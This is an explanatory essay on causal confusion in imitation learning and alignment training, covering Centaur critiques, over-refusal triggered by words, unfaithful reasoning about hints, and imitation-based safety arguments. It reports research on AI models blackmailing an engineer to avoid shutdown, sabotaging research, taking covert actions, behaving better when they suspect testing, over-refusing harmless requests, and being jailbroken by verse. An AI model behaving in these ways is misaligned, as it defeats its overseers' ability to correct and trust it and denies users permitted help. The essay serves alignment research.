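Centaur, a model of how people behave in psychology experiments, is a more literal case of imitation. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) built it by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 on text transcripts of 160 experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Only the people's choices counted towards the training loss.

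The percentages below show how much probability each model gave to the choice a person actually made. They are geometric means, calculated from each model's average log-likelihood.

| | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three-armed slot machine, absent from training | 66% | 54% | 38% |
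| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 19% | 15% | not tested |

Centaur predicted people better than Llama did in every row, but the last result is less impressive than the others. Its questions came from a law school admission test that normally offers five answers, and if the experiment kept that format, random guessing would give 20%.

These are open-loop tests, because Centaur always received the person's real earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also let it continue from its own choices. This is a closed-loop test, although they call it "open-loop". In a slot-machine task with two arms, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8.

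Other closed-loop tests were less favourable. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that when the better option became the worse one partway through a task, Centaur sometimes never switched. In a card-sorting test not in its training data, it kept applying outdated rules much more often than people did. This looks like the copycat problem, since people's recent choices are a good guide to their next one, but Centaur may instead have failed to work out the new rule.

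### What happened when critics changed the instructions

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could predict people's choices better than specialised models could, even without a description of the task. They attribute much of this advantage to patterns in people's sequences of choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, then tested three changes on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best:

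- They removed the instructions but kept the account of each trial.
- They removed everything except the choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.

Centaur still did better than the specialised models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the order to output J. With only the choices, it did better on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. But each change made its predictions significantly worse, so it had been using some of the information they removed.

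The order to output J is weaker evidence than it seems. The rest of the transcript still showed a person choosing freely instead of obeying the order. Centaur was trained to predict what the person would do next, and someone who has ignored an instruction fifty times will probably ignore it again. To separate the effect of the instruction from that of the past choices, the researchers would have had to test the first choice of each session, or use transcripts of people who had received that order.

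The test that removed instructions has a similar limitation. A reader can often guess the task if each trial reports which machine the person chose and how many points it gave. Only the test with bare choices clearly isolates the copycat cue, and its results were mixed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* also reports that Centaur behaved implausibly when given absurd instructions.

### Which parts of the prompt do such models use?

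A broader test by Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, gave a more favourable answer. They fine-tuned 14 smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Centaur's training data. They then removed parts of the prompts in 27 experiments and measured how much of the useful information remained:

retention = (ln *k* − loss after removal) / (ln *k* − loss with the full prompt)

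Here *k* is the number of options and ln *k* is the loss from guessing at random. With two options, ln *k* is 0.693, so if the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.53, retention is (0.693 − 0.53) / (0.693 − 0.50), or 0.84. The figures below are averages over eight of the models.

| Prompt | Retention |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Without the instructions | 0.84 |
| With the objects and results also replaced by vague phrases such as "some points" | −0.12 |
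| Past choices only | −0.26 |

The small loss from removing the instructions agrees with Liu and Ding's result. But the models' predictions became much worse without the details of what people had seen and what had happened after each choice. A model that relied only on past choices would have lost little. Xie and Zhu's result held for the two sequential tasks they had examined, but not on average.

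The experiment probably overstates how much the models relied on those details. Missing information alone should lower a well-calibrated model's performance no further than chance. The negative figures suggest that the altered prompts, which were unlike any in the training data, also disrupted the models' predictions.

Another of Oh and Gobet's tests comes closer to the definition of inheriting a reason, because it changes only one cue, the order of the earlier trials, and leaves the rest of the content alone. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects. The trials were independent, so their order shouldn't matter, and shuffling them hardly affected the fine-tuned models' predictions. In the other, order should matter because each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. This evidence is encouraging but limited,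 since there was only one experiment of each kind.

Their results also separate the effect of more data from the effect of a larger model. Each time they doubled the number of participants, their largest model improved by less: 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008. More people doing the same experiments would therefore add little. They did not test adding more kinds of experiment.

Model size hardly mattered for familiar experiments, where eight comparable models had losses between 0.509 and 0.537. It mattered much more for 18 experiments absent from training, where losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 and larger models did better, with no sign of a limit. All 14 fine-tuned models outperformed the best model without fine-tuning on familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones.

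Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to a different claim, that Centaur's accuracy makes it a candidate theory of the human mind. Other language models, given a description of one well-known task but no training on it, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Many mechanisms can produce the same choices, so a good fit is weak evidence about the mechanism. This objection doesn't settle whether Centaur's output follows people's reasons, because that is a question about behaviour.

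### The developers' answer

Centaur's developers had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's critique when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (The article gives the misleading instruction as "Please choose option A", but the instruction in Liu and Ding's paper was to output J.) The closest thing to a reply is a later study by many of the same developers, which doesn't address the critics directly.

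Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected almost 26 million responses from about 208,000 people for *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Fine-tuning improved Centaur's predictions of people's responses by an average of 0.28 standard deviations in tasks that its training hadn't included. This is evidence that it hadn't only memorised its training experiments. But people also tend to repeat their earlier choices within a new experiment, so a model that relied on past choices could improve there too.

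The study also found that models predicted people better before the training that turns them into assistants than after it, in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. It grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Qwen models, while the versions with only pretraining kept getting better at predicting people.

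Developers want an assistant to give the correct answer, and people in experiments often don't. A model that stops copying a common mistake predicts people less well but may follow good reasons more closely, so worse prediction after later training doesn't show that the training removed people's reasons.

Information about a person, such as age, nationality and education, hardly changed how well the models predicted that person's choices. This was true even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour. The models therefore made little use of age, although each person's earlier choices may already have revealed much of its effect.

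### Refusing because of a word

The clearest form of causal confusion in language models is over-refusal, in which a chatbot refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Röttger and colleagues published an early test for it, XSTest, in 2024. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. Later tests are much larger. According to *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts, and PHTest generates its prompts automatically.

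These tests show that finished models respond to wording, but not at which stage of training they learned to do so. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) is more informative because it runs XSTest on a model with only pretraining and on two versions of the same model with further training. It starts the pretrained-only model's replies with chosen opening words.

Experiments that change the safety training provide more direct evidence. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes one with 256 harmful requests, each containing the word drug, kill, money, steal or shoot. Every training answer explained why the request was a problem. The researchers made five versions of the data, each adding an explicit refusal to the answers for only one of the words, about 51 answers. They trained a model on each version and tested it on 250 harmless requests, 50 for each word. Each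 model complied less often with harmless requests containing the word that had been paired with refusals in its training, while its responses to the other requests hardly changed.

All the training requests were harmful, so the presence of the word could explain which answers included a refusal, but harm could not. The model learned this pattern from only 51 examples. The pattern did damage because the data contained no harmless requests with the same word. Doubling the number of harmful requests would not supply that contrast, but adding a few questions about killing Python processes might.

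Harmless wording can also become a cue for refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines what remains of a harmful request when the harmful part is removed. For instance, a request for help with an email that tricks a colleague into revealing her password might leave only "help me write an email to a colleague". The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions to refuse harmful requests. It then also refused some of the harmless remainders. It refused less often the more they reworded the remainders, so the original wording had become a cue during the safety training.

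Reliance on wording can also make a model comply when it should refuse. *Which Words a Model Fears* cites a 2025 study of 25 leading models in which harmful requests written as verse succeeded up to 18 times as often as the same kind of request in prose. The verse requests were still harmful but lacked the usual style of a harmful request. A model that refused less of everything would also refuse fewer harmless requests, so a test of whether a model has learned the reason for refusing has to include harmful requests in unusual wording too.

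### Copying a stronger model's style

Fine-tuning on another model's answers can transfer their style without the ability behind them. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), where they trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of text from ChatGPT. Human raters found these models competitive with ChatGPT because their answers were fluent, confident and well organised. But on tasks that the ChatGPT text didn't cover well, the training closed little or none of the gap in ability between the models and ChatGPT.

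Training on more of ChatGPT's answers helped little, but starting from a more capable pretrained model did help. Tone and layout appear in every answer and are easy to copy. The knowledge that makes an answer correct differs from question to question, and a small model may not have it. A model that lacks this knowledge still learns from the training examples to sound as if it has it.

This differs from causal confusion in that a small model may be unable to reproduce the facts at all, whereas a policy that brakes when the lamp comes on could have responded to the road instead. In both cases, the evaluation rewarded the easier feature. The raters judged the style, much as a policy that copies its last action can pass an open-loop driving test.

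### Does the stated reasoning reveal what moved the answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning includes what the model relied on, researchers ask a question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the hint must have influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

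In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study at Anthropic, Chen, Benton and colleagues found that when reasoning models use a hint in the prompt to answer a question, they usually don't mention it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made models mention hints more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

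Later results differ by type of model and type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, disclosed hints much more often than models without reasoning training. The comparison covered only hints about the user's own opinion. For those hints, at least, failure to disclose has become less common with reasoning training, but it has not disappeared. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin from the same year, in which a simple classifier read a model's internal state before the model had written any reasoning. The classifier predicted hint use as accurately as another language model that had read the whole explanation.

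Another study that *Lie to Me* cites gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the hints that the researchers classed as harmful, but fewer than 2% of those classed as helpful. This makes reliance on spurious cues hard to notice, because when a hint is helpful, the answer is right and nobody has a reason to question it. To find out whether the model relied on the hint, researchers have to remove or change it and see whether the answer changes.

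## Does it help to include the reasons in the training data?

Including reasons has helped language models, and in some experiments the benefit carried over to situations unlike the training data. Driving models also drive better when trained on written explanations as well as actions, but in one leading model the explanations hardly affect where the car goes.

When recordings don't show whether the driver braked for the pedestrian or the lamp, a caption can name the pedestrian as the reason. Whether this helps depends on what the caption contains. Suppose that in every recorded frame with braking, the lamp is on, a pedestrian is present and the caption reads "braking for a pedestrian". A policy that relies on the lamp can predict this caption as accurately as it predicts the braking, so adding the caption doesn't help.

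Now suppose the caption also gives the pedestrian's position, which is one of four equally common ones. The lamp doesn't reveal the position, so a policy that looks only at the lamp has a loss two bits higher per caption than one that sees the pedestrian. Training then rewards the network for detecting the pedestrian, but the braking can still depend on the lamp. The loss has two parts:

loss = −log P(caption | scene) − log P(action | scene, caption)

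When a policy is trained to write a caption giving the reason for an action and then to choose the action, its training loss has one part for the caption and one for the action. Adding detail to the captions affects the caption loss. The action loss is equally low whether the policy bases its action on the caption or on the dashboard brake light. On the road, this policy could write that a pedestrian is ahead on the left and then drive on because the brake light is off.

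Captions can also name a cause that the learner will never see. For example, drivers may slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. A car trained on their explanations has no access to the forecast, so it would randomly generate the caption "ice is forecast" on about half of all days and slow down on those days.

Explanations can teach an agent which feature matters when the rewarded behaviour is consistent with several. In *Tell Me Why!* (2022), Lampinen, Roy and colleagues trained agents by trial and error to pick the odd object out. In one experiment, several features identified the right object equally well during training, and the agents also learned to predict explanations that referred to one of those features. When the features later pointed to different objects, the agents tended to use the feature from their explanations to choose.

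### Teaching a model to reason from written rules

OpenAI applied a similar idea to its reasoning models in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024). The method has four steps:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A second model, which also sees the rules, selects the best examples.
3. The researchers delete the rules from the prompts and train a model on the reasoning and answers that remain, so it has to recall the rules by itself.
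4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the rules.

The trained models resisted more attempts to trick them into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. Greater caution alone would explain the first improvement but not the second.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) used the method to teach OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In tests unlike the training cases, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this belief made covert actions rarer. Whether deception is wrong doesn't depend on whether the model is being tested, so part of the improvement may come from another spurious cue, which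 is missing in ordinary use.

### Anthropic's comparison of training sets

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of actions and reasons. The researchers wanted to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas known as honeypots. In each one, the model acts as an autonomous assistant with a goal and discovers that it could achieve it unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The main score averages the rates at which the model blackmails someone, sabotages research and frames someone for a crime.

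Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the pretrained networks behind them. Anthropic pretrained both models before it published the test scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of it.

The first training set contained about 10,000 new honeypots in which the assistant had behaved well. For the second, the researchers added an instruction that made the assistant discuss its values while it wrote its replies, then deleted the instruction before training. In the third, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice.

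| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None of these sets | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In both honeypot sets of about 30 million tokens, the assistant always turned down the unethical option, so the difference between 15% and 3% comes from how it replied. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar result when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set.

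The advice set worked as well as a honeypot set 28 times its size, even though the assistant in its examples never faced a dilemma itself. It also did better on a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots improved the honeypot score but did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, which the researchers consider risky because it makes a fault harder to detect without removing it.

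Released models show the same pattern, but they are weaker evidence because they differ in many ways. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

The advice itself had to be good. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, in view. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The unrewritten replies had also come from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so including some ethical discussion wasn't enough.

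### Documents, stories and unused tools

Another approach was to train the pretrained network on text about Claude before any training on conversations. Claude generated articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about its constitution, as well as stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories included the character's reasons for its actions. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail.

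With a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These rates are for blackmail alone, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, and the benefit persisted through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. *Model Spec Midtraining*, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists for the same month, found that teaching a model its specification improved how later alignment training generalised.

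A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing several models, and found that those that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less. They take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behaviour separately. A gap also remained between the models' answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", even in Claude Opus 4.5.

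Another result looks more like causal confusion. In a sabotage test, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so the model's good behaviour depended partly on a spurious cue.

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no software tools, while the honeypots require it to use them. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to the training chats and varied the background instructions more, but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful, but the honeypot score still improved faster during training than with the original chats. This gain came from variety alone, since the change added no reasons. If good behaviour had gone together with the absence of tools in the earlier data, the new chats would have weakened that link.

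### Why might such training still generalise poorly?

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team, which studies what happens inside models, has been investigating incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions it wasn't allowed to take.

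The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training sets generalise much better than others, though they tested a limited range of situations. They had applied their methods to every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards, but those models also went through many other kinds of training. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

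It is also getting harder to check whether a model acts on the reasons it has learned. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If more of the reasoning stays internal, a good written explanation is weaker evidence of what determined the action.

OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach its models why the principles they follow matter. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge situations that their instructions don't cover. OpenAI acknowledged that current models don't yet fully follow the new version, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

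Examples that accompany such principles can leave the same ambiguity as demonstrations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If honesty, kindness and the user's instructions all favour the same reply, a model can't learn from the example which of them should prevail when they conflict. As in the overlap argument, it needs examples in which they do conflict.

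### Explanations for driving

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) trained the first Alpamayo driving model on recorded drives paired with short explanations that link a decision, such as slowing down, to visible causes. The model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version trained only to predict the car's path. In closed-loop simulation, it had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users and left the road 35% less often.

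NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the explanation and the planned path, which raised its measure of agreement by 37%. But agreement doesn't show that the explanation controls the path, because a network can derive both from the same cue. Changing the explanation while keeping the scene the same tests whether the path depends on the explanation. When Chembu and colleagues did this with Alpamayo in one scene, the path stayed the same.

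Learning to write the explanations may still have helped by improving how the network represents the road. *DriveFoundry* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, uses explanations partly in this way. Its annotations list the relevant features of a scene, several things the car could do, and how each feature affects those options. They also include counterfactuals, which describe how the choice would change if a feature were different. An ordinary recording shows only what the driver did, so these annotations add information about the alternatives.

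Xiaomi's model learns five tasks with one shared network: perceiving the scene, identifying causes, planning, predicting what the cameras will see, and judging the options. On its fast setting, the model plans a path without first running the part that identifies causes, so any benefit from the causal annotations must come from what the shared network learned in training. On slower settings, that part passes information to the planner as internal vectors instead of written sentences.

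Training a small version jointly on the tasks reduced its path error by about 54% without changing how it runs. That error is for the best of six predicted paths over five seconds. This is an open-loop result, and the causal annotations are only one of several additions that could explain it.

In closed-loop simulation, Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model beat Alpamayo 1.5 on every reported measure. It had fewer close encounters and left the road less often than the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, but it made less progress and had a lower overall score. These comparisons can't show how much the explanations help, because the Alpamayo models were trained on explanations too. Xiaomi also selects recordings to annotate by looking for the model's failures, so each round of training changes the mix of situations as well as the explanations.

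### Was it the reason or the extra text?

| | Compared with | Amount of data | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, honeypots with reasoning | Honeypots with good behaviour only | Same number of transcripts in a repeat | Quality and style of the replies |
| Kutasov and colleagues, rewritten advice | The same advice before rewriting | Same user requests | Quality of the advice |
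| Kutasov and colleagues, documents and stories | No such documents | Far more text | Facts about Claude, examples of good conduct |
| *Alpamayo-R1* | Predicting the path only | Explanations added | More to predict in training, text written before each plan |
| *DriveFoundry*, joint training | Training without the other tasks | Several kinds of labels added | Perception, image prediction, judging options |

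The language-model experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the reasons. The first two rows rule out the number of examples as the explanation, and the third set in the earlier table shows that a small amount of good advice can match far more text of another kind. But the same number of transcripts can contain different amounts of text, and a reply that reasons well may also be clearer or more careful in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. Many of their stories showed an AI with good psychological health, such as one that handles self-criticism well, and they are unsure whether this mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have been enough.

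A driving study could separate these effects by training three copies of a network on the same recordings, each with different captions of equal length. The first copy's captions would name the cause of each action, the second's would describe the scene without giving a reason, and the third's would name plausible but wrong causes. If the reasons matter, the first copy should brake for a pedestrian more reliably than the other two when the lamp is off. Editing its caption during a drive would then show whether it brakes because of what it has written or because learning to write captions taught it to notice pedestrians.

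## What does this mean for aligning AI by imitating humans?

An AI system that imitates a trustworthy person is about as safe as that person only in situations where it acts as they would. Causal confusion is a reason to expect the imitation to fail in some new situations, even if the system has matched the person on every test. The risk is greatest in situations that no human has been in.

The proposal has several versions. In the Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in its place and then does it. Such an agent won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a narrower argument about human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they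 had it, so an AI that did these things would be a very poor imitation of a human.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to language models. It describes prompting or fine-tuning a pretrained model to predict what capable people would write, such as the results of AI safety research, and then using the prediction.

### The argument in steps

1. A person we trust would not cause a disaster if they made the system's decisions.
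2. Training makes the system choose what that person chooses in the recorded situations.
3. A system that agrees with the person in the recorded situations also agrees with them in the situations it meets in use.
4. So the system won't cause a disaster either.

Causal confusion casts doubt on step 3. Even if a system matches the training data, we don't know what it will do when the reason for an action and the things that usually accompany it no longer occur together. Hubinger and colleagues concede that if we know only that a model learned to predict, we can't safely do anything with it, because its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs could be arbitrary. Their plan therefore also assumes that the model has learned how the world works and how people collected its training text.

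One objection to step 1 is that humans are flawed. A comment on the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* suggests that people, and therefore imitations of them, may be unsafe in extreme circumstances. Even a perfect imitator would have this fault.

Another common objection, also to step 3, is that a capable imitator may have aims of its own and imitate well during training only because that serves them. Hubinger and colleagues think hidden aims are less likely in a model trained to predict than in one trained to satisfy human preferences, because prediction is a much simpler goal to learn. Cohen and Hutter argue that training would gradually remove a hidden planner that did nothing but approve the imitation. Even if they are right, a model without hidden aims can still be causally confused. It follows the same rule throughout, but the rule relies on the wrong cue and stops working.

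One argument that Cohen and Hutter reject, which they attribute to David Krueger, does resemble causal confusion. Some human actions look like the best possible way to reach a goal, and "do whatever best reaches the goal" is a simpler rule than "do what a human would do to reach it". In a new situation, an imitator that had learned the simpler rule might seize control of everything useful. Cohen and Hutter answer that an imitator has to fit all its data, and people almost never act optimally in this sense, so the data contain a great deal of overlap. That is a good answer for this rule, but it doesn't stop an imitator from relying on a cue that has agreed with the person's reason for acting throughout the data.

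Step 2 can also fail because the AI can't do everything the human can. Christiano gives the example of a robot learning to stack blocks. The human stacks them in three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks them over in the other 5%. The robot can stack them only slowly, but it can fail exactly as the human does. A robot that always fails matches the human in 5% of trials, and one that stacks slowly never does, so the closest imitation is to fail every time. Language models have less trouble with this, since they can produce any sentence a person can.

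In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the human do the task in a way the machine can copy, while a second AI tries to tell the human's work from the machine's. Once the system is in use, it sometimes pauses so that a human can decide independently what to do. These pauses would also help against causal confusion, for the same reason that DAgger does.

Step 4 requires agreement in the cases that matter, and high average agreement doesn't ensure that. The policy that relied on the brake lamp matched the expert's actions in 98% of recorded frames but never braked for a pedestrian.

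### Asking before acting

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a safety guarantee for an imitator that asks the human when it is uncertain. It works as follows:

1. The imitator starts with a list of rules that the human might be following, each with a weight.
2. Whenever the human acts, the rules that predicted the action gain weight relative to the others.
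3. Before each action, the imitator picks out the rules to take seriously. A rule qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the likelier rules.
4. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these rules gives it.
5. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the human chooses the action.

probability of asking = 1 − sum over actions of (lowest probability under any serious rule)

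Suppose the recordings fit "brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the lamp is on" equally well, and each rule allows a 1% chance of the opposite action. A pedestrian steps out while the lamp is off. The lowest probability that either rule gives is 1% for braking and 1% for driving on, so the car asks the human with the remaining 98% probability. The human brakes, which favours the pedestrian rule by 99 to 1. If α is one in a million, the lamp rule drops out after four such answers.

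The objection therefore doesn't apply to the method in this example, even though the recordings contained no overlap. Disagreement between plausible rules triggers a query before anything has gone wrong.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also simulated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million candidate rules to consider. Over 20 runs, it queried the demonstrator an average of 487 times in 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which involved choosing a restaurant. No client left because the choices had stopped matching their taste.

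The general guarantee has three parts. The chance that the human's true rule ever drops off the serious list is at most α/*w*, where *w* is the rule's starting weight. The imitator asks questions less often over time. As long as the true rule stays on the list, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own initiative than the human would be to take it. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the human in charge therefore remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, although the bound is loose.

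The assumptions are demanding:

- The list has to contain the human's true rule, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider infeasible in many real settings.
- Someone has to choose α without knowing *w*.
- A human has to be available whenever the imitator asks.
- The human and the imitator act on the same history, which leaves out hidden causes such as the ice forecast.

The choice of α brings back the preference for simple cues. A natural way to set the starting weights is to halve a rule's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. If recognising pedestrians takes a million more bits than reading the lamp, the pedestrian rule starts with 2^(−1,000,000) times the lamp rule's weight, and recordings without overlap never change that ratio. Unless α is about that small, the imitator ignores the pedestrian rule and follows the lamp without asking.

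A small α makes the bound on the imitator's questions very weak. With two possible actions, a *w* of one in a thousand and an α of one in a hundred thousand, the bound allows the imitator to ask at every step for about 5 × 10^19 steps. At ten steps per second, that is 150 billion years. This is a worst case, and the travel agent's imitator did far better.

The method also takes too much computation to run at scale. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a practical approximation as an open problem. A group of separately trained networks might replace the list of rules, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same possibility.

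### The agent that ran past the coin

The same ambiguity appears when a system learns from rewards instead of demonstrations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach.

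They also checked which cue the agent followed. When they made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. It had learned to go right, not to reach the coin or the wall.

A success rate alone would have hidden this. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way ran straight past coins that weren't in its path. It still collected 59% of randomly placed coins, which would look like partial success if a baseline agent hadn't collected 55.5%.

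The levels in Langosco and colleagues' experiment were randomly generated and varied a lot, but the coin's position never changed. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese that was at first always in the upper right corner. The agent kept using location as a cue until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

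An imitator would face the same problem if it copied a player who always found the coin at the end, and moving the coin would help it too.

The 2% figure from CoinRun doesn't apply to imitating humans. The coin is easy to see, whereas the camera in the pedestrian example erred in more than 2% of frames, so changing 2% of frames wasn't enough. The CoinRun agent also got no reward for a level if it missed the coin, so it learned from its own mistakes, unlike a behavioral clone. And Langosco and colleagues knew which correlation to break because they had created it, but nobody has a list of everything that correlates with good conduct in human writing.

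### Variety, reasoning and further training

Defenders of imitation can reply that human text is varied enough to break the link between good conduct and most cues that merely accompany it. This is the best support for step 3 in situations that people often write about. But a small amount of later training can introduce new cues. For example, Kutasov and colleagues' model behaved worse if the AI in a scenario wasn't called Claude.

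Text also contains many cues to what good work looks like. Hubinger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to continue a document titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they labelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote that the report presented a full solution. The label changed what the model wrote, but they could not tell whether it had led the model to make its best attempt. They suggest training on text tagged with its date and web address, so that a user can ask for writing from a particular reliable source.

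A second reply is that a capable model can reason about an unfamiliar situation or ask for help. Lampinen and colleagues' networks did learn from recordings alone how to run experiments. But Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator asks for help because it keeps track of rival rules. A network that has learned only the lamp rule may assign a high probability to driving on when a pedestrian appears, in which case nothing would prompt it to ask.

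Developers can also correct an imitator through further training on its own behaviour, which has clearly helped in driving, but it is less certain how well such corrections generalise. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused otherwise identical questions labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% but lowered accuracy on the B questions from 40% to zero, because it had trained the model to answer as Alice.

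In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026, and further training on 2026 didn't help with 2027. These results show that a developer could correct a system every year and still have no assurance about the following year. Barzdukas and colleagues built these models to fail in this way, so we can't tell from their results how often it happens naturally.

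Reinforcement learning can also exploit an imitator's uncertainty. Developers often limit how far this training can move a model from its original, imitative behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the limit gives little protection in unprecedented situations, even for an idealised imitator that weighs every possible rule. Such an imitator gives a small probability to simple actions that no human would take, and reinforcement learning can increase it. More demonstrations barely help, because they make simple unprecedented events rarer at a rate slower than any computable function that grows without limit.

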